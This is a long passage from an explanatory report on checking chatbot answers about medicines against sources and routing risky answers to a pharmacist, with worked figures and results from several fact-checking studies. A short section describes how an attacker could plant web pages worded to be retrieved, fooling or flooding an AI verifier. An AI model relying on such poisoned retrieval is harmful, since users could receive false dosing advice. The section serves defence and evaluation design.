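- "Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor."
- "Adults with high blood pressure: start with 10 mg once a day. The usual range afterwards is 20 to 40 mg once a day."
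- "Anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs) may weaken the effect on blood pressure. In patients who are older, dehydrated or have reduced kidney function, they may make kidney function worse."

The model drafts five sentences. "Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor. Adults with high blood pressure usually start on 20 mg once a day. Ibuprofen can make it less effective. Three days is too short to affect your kidneys. The tablets are pleasantly small." The starting dose is the deliberately altered fact, and the reassurance about three days isn't in the label. The program drops the last sentence because it is an opinion and rewrites the others.

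| Claim after rewriting | What the label provides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor | The same statement | Supported |
| The usual starting dose of lisinopril for adults with high blood pressure is 20 mg once a day | 10 mg once a day | Refuted |
| Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure | The statement about NSAIDs | Supported, once a second passage confirms that ibuprofen is an NSAID |
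| Taking ibuprofen with lisinopril for three days is too short to affect the kidneys | A warning about the kidneys, with no length of time | Unresolved |

To check the second claim, a program has to compare the starting dose in the answer with the starting dose on the label. A program that looked only for the number and the frequency would pass the claim, because "20 mg once a day" fits the passage on doses. In that passage, 20 mg is the bottom of the usual range for later treatment.

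The service can correct that sentence by copying the 10 mg from the label and then checking the sentence again. For the fourth claim, it searches again for the combination and "short-term use", and finds nothing. It should add the label's warning and refer the question to the pharmacist, who can ask the user's age and whether her kidneys are healthy. If the service only deleted the unsupported sentence, every remaining claim would be supported, but the answer would not mention the kidneys and would leave her question unanswered, which was whether she could take ibuprofen for a few days.

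### Saving searches and model calls

After splitting the answer, SAFE can make up to 13 calls to models and search engines for each claim, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026): two to make the claim self-contained and test its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one to give a verdict. For the four claims in this example, that is up to 52 calls. VeriScore would make 13 in total, with one extraction for each of the five sentences and one search and one verdict for each of the four claims.

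*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reduces this further by searching before splitting the answer into claims. It uses each sentence as a query, puts all the results in one long text, and has a single model extract and judge the claims in one pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this 8-billion-parameter model on claims and verdicts from VeriScore. An average answer in their timing test had 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore took 21.4 seconds to search and 83.0 to extract and judge the claims. VeriFastScore took 13.5 and 9.5, a total of 23 seconds, which is still a long time to hold an answer back. These averages make it about 4.5 times faster, although the paper gives the overall gain as 6.6 times.

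VeriFastScore loses some accuracy. It reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict and 17.6% with a different one, and missed 15%. One of the researchers also checked 401 of its claims, from 21 answers, by hand. About 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong given the evidence retrieved, and in 76% of those cases VeriFastScore had marked an unsupported claim as supported. It missed claims in about 29% of the answers, and in half of those it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences. Because a missed claim gets no verdict, and so no warning, a service using such a model should make sure that every sentence yields either a claim or a recorded reason for having none.

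EAVer saves work by sharing searches among related claims. A model lists the claims and gives each a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a label for the person or thing it is mainly about. Claims with the same label form a group. If the model rates every claim in a group high, it judges them all without searching. If it rates any claim medium or low, it runs one search for the group, condenses the results into a one-sentence memo and then judges all the claims. The memo stays in the model's input, so the model can also use it when judging later groups. In the lisinopril example, all four claims might share the label "lisinopril", and a single doubtful one would trigger a search for all of them. That search would have to cover both the dose and the ibuprofen, which is hard to do well with one query.

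Zheng and colleagues trained EAVer on 1,447 worked demonstrations and compared it with the earlier methods on two sets of answers.

| | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore's set | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 63 | 64% | 62 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 63 | 55% | 61 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 71 | 38% | 65 | 36% |
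| EAVer, 8 billion parameters | 3 | 73 | 42% | 74 | 36% |

The results on FaStFact-Bench deserve more weight because people labelled the claims in it. The labels in the VeriFastScore set came from VeriScore itself, and when Zheng and colleagues ran VeriScore again with GPT-4.1 as its model, it scored only 63 against those labels. On FaStFact-Bench, EAVer scored 9 points higher than VeriFastScore with about a fifth of the searches, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. "Unsupported" here includes claims that the evidence fails to confirm, so the share of false claims it would accept may differ. The rate is still high enough that a service should measure its own on answers about medicines before relying on such a check.

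Zheng and colleagues measured the number of searches and the length of the model's output, but not the time taken. Fewer searches may not make EAVer faster, because it handles its groups one after another and pauses for each search, whereas VeriFastScore can run all its searches at once.

### Skipping claims the checker is confident about

A checker that skips the search relies on its own memory, which a source check is meant to avoid. Without searching, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model behind EAVer accepted about 89% of the unsupported claims in each of the two sets. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, accepted 69% in one and 42% in the other.

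Training seems to have taught EAVer to choose its searches fairly well. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule, searches per answer on FaStFact-Bench rose from 4.1 to 7.65, but macro-F1 fell from 74.05 to 72.19 and the share of unsupported claims accepted hardly changed.

That average doesn't show whether skipping is safe. On the VeriFastScore set, EAVer's verdicts were right for 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence ones and 80.4% of low-confidence ones. It was therefore wrong about roughly one high-confidence claim in seven, only slightly better than its record on low-confidence claims. EAVer still searched for some high-confidence claims because they shared a group with a doubtful one, so the 85.1% figure doesn't cover skipped claims alone. It also doesn't show how many mistakes were false claims accepted and how many were true claims rejected.

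A checker can be right about nearly all the claims it skips and still miss a large share of the errors. Suppose the example service again has 50 wrong claims a day, and its checker skips 6,000 of the 8,000 claims, accepting them all. If 12 of the 50 are among them, the checker is right about 99.8% of what it skips. Yet the service can catch at most 38 of the 50, or 76%, however good its searches are. The 12 it misses may also be the worst ones to miss. Models learn from much the same text, so a popular misconception that led the writing model to make a wrong claim could also make the checking model confident in it.

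The service could look up a random sample of the skipped claims to estimate how many are wrong, but it would expect to find only one wrong claim in a sample of 500. It is safer to look up every claim about a dose, an interaction or a reason not to take a medicine, whatever the checker's confidence, and to let the checker skip claims such as that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor.

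## What retrieval checks miss and wrongly flag

A source check that looks up every claim can still be wrong about some of them. Its error rate depends heavily on the text, so a check that catches most false claims in one collection may catch few in another.

### Errors that clinicians had marked

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested source checks on MedExpert, a set of 540 medical questions with long chatbot answers. Clinicians in mental health and prenatal care had marked the false statements and given their reasons. Of about 10,200 sentences, 224 contained a marked error.

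A program split the answers into 27,751 claims and retrieved ten passages for each from a collection of 30.3 million passages drawn from PubMed, medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. A verifier model then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, no evidence, or ambiguous (the passages conflict). The last two verdicts leave the claim unresolved. Huang and colleagues tried four retrievers and six verifier models. Their main results come from using GPT-5.4 as the verifier with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest retriever. They also tested this pair on SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from biomedical abstracts.

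| Verdicts that count as a flag | Catch rate, MedExpert | Precision, MedExpert | Catch rate, SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 17.0% | about 5.6% | 81.4% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 33.9% | about 3.2% | 86.9% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 45.1% | about 3.0% | 97.0% |

The precision figures follow from the paper's catch rates and F1 scores. They imply that flagging only refuted claims caught 38 of the 224 wrong sentences and raised about 640 false alarms. Flagging both refuted and unresolved claims caught 101 wrong sentences but also flagged about 3,200 correct ones, nearly a third of all correct sentences.

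Mistral Small 3, an older and much smaller verifier, caught more than the 17%, reaching 24.6% from refuted claims alone with slightly lower precision. Huang and colleagues attribute this mostly to luck. They had another model examine the verifiers' written reasoning, and it labelled every step sound in 89% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 64% of Mistral's. These labels are uncertain, because they agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

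Many of the clinicians' marks also did not identify factual errors. Five clinicians reviewed 225 marked sentences and confirmed only 86. They found no factual error in 63 others, treated 39 marks as general comments, and reclassified 37 as omissions, which a check of individual claims can't detect. The check caught 25.6% of the 86 confirmed errors when only refuted claims counted, and 55.8% when all unresolved claims counted too. These rates may be too high, because the reviewers could see the six verifiers' votes and reasoning and may have dismissed some real errors that the verifiers had accepted as correct. With only 86 errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 25.6% runs from 17.5% to 35.7%.

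A flag on a wrong sentence doesn't always point to the error. At its widest setting, the check flagged 48 of the 86 wrong sentences, but in 10 of those 48 its reason didn't match the clinicians'. It did not flag the other 38 wrong sentences, and had marked every claim in them as supported.

### Missing, hidden and mismatched evidence

Huang and colleagues give three causes for the low catch rates: the collection may not hold the evidence, the search may not find it, or the evidence may not match the scope of the claim.

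To study missing evidence, the researchers took four sets of claims, each with its own small collection of sources, and had the check search the 30.3 million passages instead. They then compared document titles to see how much of the original evidence the large collection held.

| Set of claims | Original evidence in the large collection | Catch rate, refuted only | Catch rate, all unresolved added |
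|---|---|---|---|
| CovidFact | 14% | 33.7% | 76.3% |
| HealthVer | 42% | 37.5% | 74.6% |
| SciFact-Open | 81% | 78.7% | 98.9% |
| SciFact | 90% | 81.4% | 97.0% |

The check did far better on the two sets whose evidence was mostly present. Those sets are also easier because their claims come straight from scientific abstracts, so missing evidence can't explain the whole difference. The share of titles is also not the same as evidence coverage, because a different document might support or refute the same claim.

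MedExpert has no such figure, and neither does a working service, because nobody has listed the right passage for each claim in advance. A service can estimate its coverage by having a pharmacist take a random sample of claims and search the collection by hand for passages that settle them. If she finds one for 170 of 200 claims, coverage is about 85%, and even a perfect check would leave about 15% of claims unresolved. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems in which a model directs its own searches, describes a worse outcome, in which the model attaches an irrelevant passage to the claim because the output format requires a source.

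Retrieval can miss evidence that exists. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested the winning system from a 2025 fact-checking competition on several collections. The system's first five results contained 73% of the relevant documents when it searched 5,183 biomedical abstracts, but only 10% when it searched 394,269 abstracts for climate claims. The climate claims came from social media, so their informal wording probably contributed to the drop, along with the size of the collection. Replacing the search results with evidence selected by people raised the models' accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. On the climate claims, the language models did better with no evidence than with passages from a simple keyword search.

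An improved search that leaves fewer claims unresolved doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Huang and colleagues' check found no evidence for 26% of claims when it used MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical searches, and for 8% when it used Qwen3. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in claims marked "supported", from 65% to 78%. The catch rate rose from 19.8% to 25.6%, but this difference could be due to chance.

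Even when a search succeeds, the evidence it finds may not match the claim directly. Huang and colleagues give the example of checking a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours against a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. A 400 mg dose is within that range for someone who weighs 60 kg (300 to 600 mg) but not for someone who weighs 35 kg (175 to 350 mg). The checker has to assume a weight, convert the dose, and decide whether the passage applies to adults.

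Other claims need two passages. One source might link old age to declining liver function, and another might link declining liver function to a lower dose, without either stating that older patients need a lower dose. The evidence can also be narrower than the claim. If it comes only from men aged 18 to 65, the checker must judge whether it holds for everyone. Only 27% of the passages that Qwen3 retrieved matched the claim's scope exactly, and only 14.5% also met the other criteria, which covered topic, source reliability, whether the passage took a position, and whether its text was intact.

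### Whether search agents remove the limit

Huang and colleagues call these limits structural, meaning that stronger components won't remove them. In their tests, letting GPT-5.4 reason about eight times as long left its catch rate at 25.6%. Training one weak model on medical text raised its catch rate only from 8.1% to 16.3%. Replacing the fixed collection with Google results reduced the catch rate to 17.4%.

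However, all these versions used the claim as the query, searched once, and had the verifier give a verdict on whatever came back. The experiments are good evidence against that procedure, but they don't test a search agent, which can read the first results and search again for what is missing.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built such an agent for checking research reports. The agent reads the whole report for context, writes several queries and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks each document follow-up questions about details the summary may have left out. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it starts another round. The team compared the agent with older methods on 621 claims, using GPT-4.1 as the underlying model throughout.

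| | Accuracy | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 80% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | about 77% |
| GPT-Researcher, a general search agent | 69.1% | 1% | about 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval, the new agent | 83.4% | 12% | about 76% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. It shows that the new agent caught no more unsupported claims than SAFE, but it wrongly flagged far fewer supported ones because it could find evidence that SAFE's short search snippets didn't contain. Searching more is not enough by itself, since GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every claim, and a larger search budget made it slightly less accurate.

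The comparison probably favours the new agent. Experts had revised the test's labels in several rounds after seeing the verdicts and arguments of earlier checkers, including versions of this agent. The researchers had also planted many of the errors. On SciFact, the agent agreed with the existing labels for 84.6% of claims, and its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7% after the team reviewed only the disagreements. That review would have missed any claims where the agent and the label were both wrong.

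There is less evidence from medicine. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical checker trained to decide when to search. Training improved its accuracy even on questions where the original model had already searched, so better queries or closer reading must have helped. The tests used separate claims and answer options, which are easier to score than the open-ended answers in MedExpert.

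"Structural" therefore seems too strong a word for evidence that is hard to find or has to be pieced together, since agents have made progress on both, but it is still accurate for evidence that isn't in the sources at all. It is unclear whether an agent would catch more of the errors that clinicians marked. The table gives some reason for doubt, because the improvement there was a reduction in false alarms.

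The DeepFact-Eval agent cost $1.16 per claim, or $9,280 a day for the example service's 8,000 claims. GPT-5.4's verdicts on MedExpert cost about half a cent each, or $43 a day, not counting the search. Checking claims in groups of ten lowered the agent's cost to $0.21 per claim, but also lowered its accuracy to 76.3%. A service could run a cheap check on every claim and send only the flagged ones to an agent, which would clear many of the false alarms, but errors that the cheap check missed would never reach the agent.

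### Citations that do not support their sentence

A check can open the pages that the writing model cited instead of running a new search. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models with web search, then compared 761,495 citing sentences with the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence misrepresented the page or had no basis in it. Rates for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. A single small model, GPT-4o-mini, made all the judgements, though it agreed well with human annotators on a sample.

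Seo and colleagues also judged whether each source was of a suitable type for the subject. A personal blog, for example, might be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. They found that 27.1% of citations failed this test, and that the models that represented their sources most accurately often did not choose the best ones. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of cases, while a Claude Haiku model cited unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time and misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of cases. A check that tests only whether the page supports the sentence would rate the Haiku model higher and miss its unsuitable sources.

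Research agents, which write long reports from many searches, have a similar problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on such reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements that cited them. Raising the search limit from 2 tool calls to 150 reduced the supported share from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

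Some of that decline may come from the method. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If more searching led the models to write longer passages between citations, the method would check more sentences against pages cited only for a later sentence.

Invented links are easier to deal with. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 10.7% of the links from two research agents were invented, against 4.8% for eight ordinary models with search. The rates for the two agents were 13.3% and 3.5%. An ordinary program can test whether a link opens, but a dead link wasn't necessarily invented. Another 5.5% of the agents' links also failed to open, and most of one agent's dead links were out-of-date addresses.

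### Outdated, careless and planted sources

A claim can match its source and still be wrong because the source is wrong. Suppose the manufacturer adds a warning to a leaflet in March and the service's collection still holds the January version. The check will mark the old advice as supported and may mark the correct new advice as refuted, so one outdated document can cause both misses and false alarms. The service should store a version date with every passage and remove each leaflet when a new one replaces it. Huang and colleagues could not measure how much outdated text contributed to their results, because the passages in their collection have no dates.

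When a model searches the web, the risk of an out-of-date answer depends partly on how much of a page it reads. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) compared seven configurations of models with search. Their answers were out of date in 6.4% of cases when they relied on search snippets alone, and in 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. The models chose whether to open a page, so differences between models or questions may explain part of the gap, but it is still sensible for a check to open every page it relies on.

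Outdated answers also tended to have citations that didn't support them. This was true of 27 of their 33 citations, compared with 6 of the 694 citations attached to current answers. Checking an answer against its own citation would therefore expose many outdated answers, but not where the cited page agreed with the answer, as with the other 6 of those 33 citations.

Loose wording on reputable sites can mislead a checker. One MedExpert answer included the claim that dizziness on standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. A clinician marked this as false because orthostatic hypotension is a diagnosis that requires a measured fall in blood pressure, which not everyone who feels dizzy has. GPT-5.4 refuted the claim when given passages from the medical collection but accepted it when given Google results, partly because an article from a university hospital put the medical term in brackets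 after "Feeling dizzy when standing up".

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Retrievers tend to favour passages that resemble the query, so a page that repeats a false claim in wording close to the query is likely to be retrieved. Huang and colleagues instruct their verifier to judge only from the passages it receives. This keeps it from relying on its memory, but a planted passage then counts as much as a genuine one. If genuine passages contradict the planted one, the verdict should be ambiguous, and a service that flags only refuted claims would let the answer through. An attacker could also publish pages that falsely contradict correct advice, which would fill the pharmacist's queue with false alarms.

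Counting how many pages agree is a weak defence against planted false pages, because one person can publish many pages. A collection of official leaflets is much harder to manipulate if outsiders can't add to it. Neither Huang's nor Seo's team planted false pages, so their error rates don't show how often such an attack would succeed. Seo's team did show how exposed models are to interested parties. They chose subjects partly because businesses have a reason to influence opinion about them, and found that company pages made up 21% of the citations and blogs and social media another 29%.

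### Errors shared by the writer and the checker

A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers catches 60% of the example service's 50 wrong answers. If their misses are independent, together they catch 84% and miss 8 answers. If they miss the same answers, together they still miss 20.

Direct measurements of this overlap are scarce, but Zheng and colleagues' results suggest it could be large. They asked six general-purpose models from three companies to judge claims without searching. The models accepted 41% to 97% of the unsupported claims, depending on the model and the set of answers. All six models leaned towards acceptance, so replacing one company's model with another's would not remove the problem. The figures don't show whether the models accepted the same claims, which determines the value of a second checker.

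Searching makes a checker less dependent on its memory, but it doesn't always correct a wrong belief. Zheng and colleagues collected 405 training examples from their checker's mistakes in which it had accepted unsupported claims despite having found enough evidence to reject them. Two different models that read the same outdated leaflet will probably make the same mistake, so independent checks require different sources as well as different models. A service can test for independence by running both checkers on answers with known errors. If each checker misses 40% of the errors and they are independent, about 16% of the errors should get past both. A much higher figure means that the checkers tend to miss the same errors.

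### Removing claims below a calibrated score

The checks described so far come without any promise about how many errors will remain. Conformal filtering is a statistical method that offers one. It gives each claim a score and deletes the claims that score too low, with a cut-off chosen so that a set share of answers should contain no unsupported claim. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested it on answers that models wrote after up to three rounds of searching. The procedure has four steps:

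1. Score every claim. For each retrieved document, the program multiplies the document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and the claim gets the highest result.
2. Take a set of calibration answers whose claims have already been labelled as supported or not. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every unsupported claim.
3. Sort these cut-offs and choose one high enough for the target share of answers.
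4. Delete every claim below that cut-off from new answers.

Suppose an answer has a true claim that scores 0.8, a false one at 0.6 and another true one at 0.5. To remove the false claim, the answer's cut-off must be just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.5. With 30 calibration answers, as in this study, the standard rule for a 90% target uses the 28th lowest of their cut-offs. For a 95% target it uses the highest, so a single difficult answer can set the cut-off that the service applies to every other answer.

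The guarantee is that a new answer, after filtering, has at least the target probability of containing only supported claims. This probability is an average over all questions, so a service could meet a 90% target overall while doing much worse on questions about drug interactions, if those are a small part of its traffic. The guarantee also requires the calibration answers and the new ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mixture of questions and conditions. A new medicine, a revised leaflet or a different group of users can violate this assumption. The labels on the calibration answers must also be correct.

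Rehman and Yeh ran two models on three sets of general-knowledge questions, with 60 questions in each. The ranges below cover all six combinations.

| | No filter | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claim | 56–76% | 89–91% | 96–97% |
| Answers with at least one claim left | 100% | 32–78% | 10–51% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 20–60% | 4–31% |

All six combinations met the 95% target, and those that missed the 90% target fell short by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the method achieved this largely by deleting text. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. When GPT-4o-mini answered one set of real search queries at the 95% target, 96.4% of its answers passed, but only 9.7% still had any content. Of those, 72% were fully supported, barely more than the 70% at the 80% target. The filter did better on trivia questions,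 where raising the target from 80% to 95% increased the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported from 81% to 95%.

These results depend on how well the score separates true claims from false ones. The guarantee holds even for a poor score, but the service then has to delete more true claims to remove the false ones. Similarity is a poor score for doses, since a right dose and a wrong one can have nearly the same wording. A service could instead use a verifier's confidence as the score and calibrate that.

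In each experiment, the model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims, although it could see the reference answer while labelling. Any error it repeated when labelling would count as a supported claim, and the guarantee would then cover agreement with the model rather than truth. For medicines, pharmacists would have to label the calibration answers. The service would also have to protect warnings from deletion, because the guarantee doesn't cover what an answer leaves out.

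### A day's flags in the example service

Suppose the example service uses a check that catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones. These rates are assumptions, like the service's other figures. Of the 50 answers with a material error, the check flags 30 and misses 20. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct answers. The pharmacist receives 125 flagged answers, of which 30 (24%) are wrong.

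If the catch rate is only 30%, the check flags 15 wrong answers and misses 35. The pharmacist now receives 110 flagged answers, of which 14% are wrong. Her workload falls by only 12%, even though the check misses 15 more errors a day, so the number of flags is a poor measure of how well the check works.

A 10% false-alarm rate for whole answers is also hard to achieve. If each answer has eight claims and mistakes are independent, the check can wrongly flag only about 1.3% of correct claims. On MedExpert, the check that flagged only refuted claims wrongly flagged about 6.5% of correct sentences. At that rate, about 42% of correct eight-sentence answers would contain at least one false alarm, and the pharmacist would receive about 395 correct answers a day instead of 95.

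## Deciding which answers go to an expert

On the figures assumed above, the source check flags 125 answers a day, of which 30 are wrong. A flag alone doesn't justify a referral, because a pharmacist's time costs money and she sometimes misses an error or introduces one. The service needs a rule that weighs these drawbacks against the harm of releasing a wrong answer.

### From declining to deferring

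The oldest such rule comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) considers when a machine should decline to name a character. Suppose a misread character costs $200 and a refusal costs $10. If the machine's best guess has probability p of being wrong, guessing costs $200p on average, while declining costs $10. The machine should decline when p is above 10/200, or 5%. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of refusals.

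Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty. In a service with experts, a declined answer goes to a person, and the result depends on how good she is at that kind of question. Learning to defer takes this into account. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which each option has an expected loss and a fee, and the system chooses the option with the lowest total. With one model and one expert, the system refers an answer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus her fee. The system learns to estimate these losses from past cases.

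Suppose two draft answers each have a 10% chance of a material error, so releasing either costs $20 on average. The first is about a standard dose. On such questions the pharmacist misses 5% of errors and changes 0.5% of correct answers into wrong ones. Her mistakes cost $1.90 on average, so with her $10 fee a referral costs $11.90. The second is about a rare combination of drugs, where she misses 60% of errors and changes 5% of correct answers into wrong ones. Referring it costs $31, which is more than releasing it. Chow's rule would refer both answers, but learning to defer would refer only the first. For the second, the service might do better to decline the question and send the user to their doctor, if the trouble and delay cost less than $20.

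### The threshold for the example service

For the example service, assume that a wrong answer costs $200, a review costs $10, and the pharmacist misses 15% of errors and spoils 2% of correct answers. Assume also that a spoiled answer does as much harm as any other wrong one. For an answer with error probability p:

1. Releasing it costs 200p on average.
2. Referring it costs the $10 fee, plus 200 × 0.15p for errors she misses, plus 200 × 0.02(1 − p) for answers she spoils. This adds up to 14 + 26p.
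3. Referral is cheaper when 200p > 14 + 26p, which means p > 14/174, or about 8%.

In general, the threshold is (f/L + s) / (1 − m + s), where L is the cost of a wrong answer, f is the expert's fee, m is the share of errors the expert misses, and s is the share of correct answers the expert spoils. With a perfect reviewer, m and s are zero and the threshold is Chow's f/L.

The error rate is 24% among the flagged answers, well above the threshold, and 2.3% (20 of 875) among the unflagged answers, well below it. The service should therefore refer the flagged answers to an expert and release the rest.

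| Policy | Reviews a day | Wrong answers reaching users | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 50 | $10,000 |
| Refer flagged answers | 125 | 26.4 | $6,530 |
| Refer everything | 1,000 | 26.5 | $15,300 |
| Refer only the 50 wrong answers (impossible in practice) | 50 | 7.5 | $2,000 |

Reviewing every answer would let through about as many wrong answers as reviewing only the flagged ones, because the pharmacist would correct 17 errors in the 875 unflagged answers and introduce about 17 new ones. A higher cost per wrong answer wouldn't change this. The threshold for review falls to 3.4% if a wrong answer costs $1,000 and to 2.4% if it costs $10,000, but it can't fall below 2.3%, where she introduces as many errors as she removes. If a wrong answer costs only $50, the threshold rises to 25%, and even the flagged answers are not quite worth reviewing.

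The spoiling rate therefore matters as much as the fee, but a service is less likely to have measured it. The 2% is an assumption, and a later section covers the evidence on reviewers' errors. The fee is also too low if pharmacists are busy, because each referral then delays the others in the queue.

Using $200 for every error also ignores large differences between questions. An error about a blood thinner may cost a hundred times as much as one about how to store a cream. The service can group its questions into a few classes, estimate the cost of an error in each, and calculate separate thresholds. The estimates will be rough, but less rough than using one threshold for every question, which assumes that all errors cost the same.

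### Where the probabilities come from

The simplest way to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, given a checker's verdict, is to count past errors. Pharmacists label a sample of past answers, and the service records how often flagged and unflagged answers were wrong. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, discuss an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for stacking blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Seven of the eight rejected plans were therefore invalid, but so were 41% of the accepted plans. Samani and Atkeson conclude that this check is worthwhile only if avoiding seven bad plans is worth more than running 100 checks and losing one good plan.

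A finer estimate gives each answer its own score. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, compare several ways to get one:

- Ask a model to state the probability that the answer is correct.
- Ask several times and average the replies.
- Ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word.
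- Repeat that comparison with parts of the network switched off at random, and average the results.

The judging model can be the one that wrote the answer or a larger one. Judging an answer takes less computation than writing one, because the model reads a lot of text but produces very little.

Raw scores of this kind can rarely be read as probabilities. A model may give 95% to answers that are right 80% of the time. Scores are calibrated if they match observed error rates, so that about 10% of the answers scored at 10% risk are wrong. Fanconi and van der Schaar calibrate theirs by fitting a curve from raw scores to observed results on 100 labelled questions. That is too few for the example service, since 100 random answers would contain only about five wrong ones. The service could label a larger share of the flagged answers, where errors are common, than of the rest, and then weight the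 two groups back to their true proportions.

Confidence scores may need separate calibration for long exchanges. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks. A medicines conversation is shorter and simpler, but a service that calibrates only on first replies won't know how reliable the scores are by the tenth reply.

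### What miscalibration costs

By the sums above, referring an answer instead of releasing it saves an average of 174p − 14 dollars. The saving is about $28 if p is 24%, but the service loses $10 if p is 2.3%.

An accurate average error rate can lead to the wrong decision for some of the answers it covers. Suppose 100 of the 875 unflagged answers concern interactions between drugs, and 12 of the 20 missed errors are among them. Their true error rate is 12%, but a service that uses the 2.3% average for all unflagged answers will release them, which costs $688 a day more than referring them. The other 775 answers have an error rate of about 1%, so releasing those is right.

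An error in the estimate matters only if it moves an answer across the threshold. Estimating 40% when the true probability is 24% makes no difference, because the service refers the answer either way. When an estimate falls on the wrong side, the threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability, so the true probability is no further from the threshold than the size of the error. The extra cost per answer is therefore at most $174 times the error, or $8.70 if the estimate is off by five percentage points.

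Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a similar bound for a small model that can hand over to a larger one while it is still writing. He argues that better calibration helps more than a cleverer decision rule, and that confident errors do the most damage. Once the answer is complete, his rule is to hand over if its chance of being correct is below the larger model's success rate minus the ratio of the fee to the cost of an error. If the expert were a pharmacist who ignored the draft and got 97% of answers right, the service would refer answers with less than a 92% chance of being correct, which is again an error probability above 8%. Earlier in the answer, the threshold also depends on the cost of the text still to be written and on what that text might reveal. Shaikh tested the idea on one pair of coding models and confirmed two of his three predictions. The test used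 a fixed threshold, so it provides little evidence about the more complicated timing rule.

The score must separate risky answers from safe ones as well as be calibrated, and the source check helps it do so. A score that gives every answer a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated for the example service, because 50 of the service's 1,000 answers are wrong. But 5% is below the threshold, so the service would refer nothing and pay the full $10,000 a day.

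### A larger model before the pharmacist

A cascade tries cheap options before expensive ones. In Fanconi and van der Schaar's version, a small model answers first. If its confidence is high and its uncertainty is low, the system releases the answer. If its confidence is low, a larger model answers instead. If either model is too uncertain, the question goes to a person. They tested the cascade on general and medical multiple-choice questions and report that it was usually more accurate and cheaper than a single model.

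Two features of the design would cause trouble in a medicines service. First, the system decides whether to involve a person using the standard deviation of the estimated probability, not the probability itself. The standard deviation can be small even when an answer is probably wrong, and the system would then release the larger model's answer. Second, the formula that sets the thresholds adds a fixed penalty for each referral but none for the expert's errors, so the last stage of the cascade follows Chow's rule rather than learning to defer.

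The cascade adjusts its thresholds during use, but it receives the correct answer only for questions it refers to an expert. It therefore gets no feedback on confident mistakes, where feedback is most needed. Randomly checking accepted answers, as Hajihashemi and Shen do, would help here too.

For the example service, the middle stage could be the DeepFact search agent, used only on flagged claims. At $1.16 per claim, checking one flagged claim in each of the 125 answers costs $145 a day. Suppose the agent clears 76 of the 95 false alarms but also wrongly clears 3 of the 30 real errors. The pharmacist then gets 46 answers, of which 59% are wrong. The 79 cleared answers have an error rate of 3.8%, so releasing them is right. The daily cost falls from $6,530 to about $6,090 and her workload falls by nearly two thirds, but one more wrong answer a day reaches users. Whether this is worthwhile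 depends on whether $200 is a fair estimate of the cost of an error.

### Asking when several options remain
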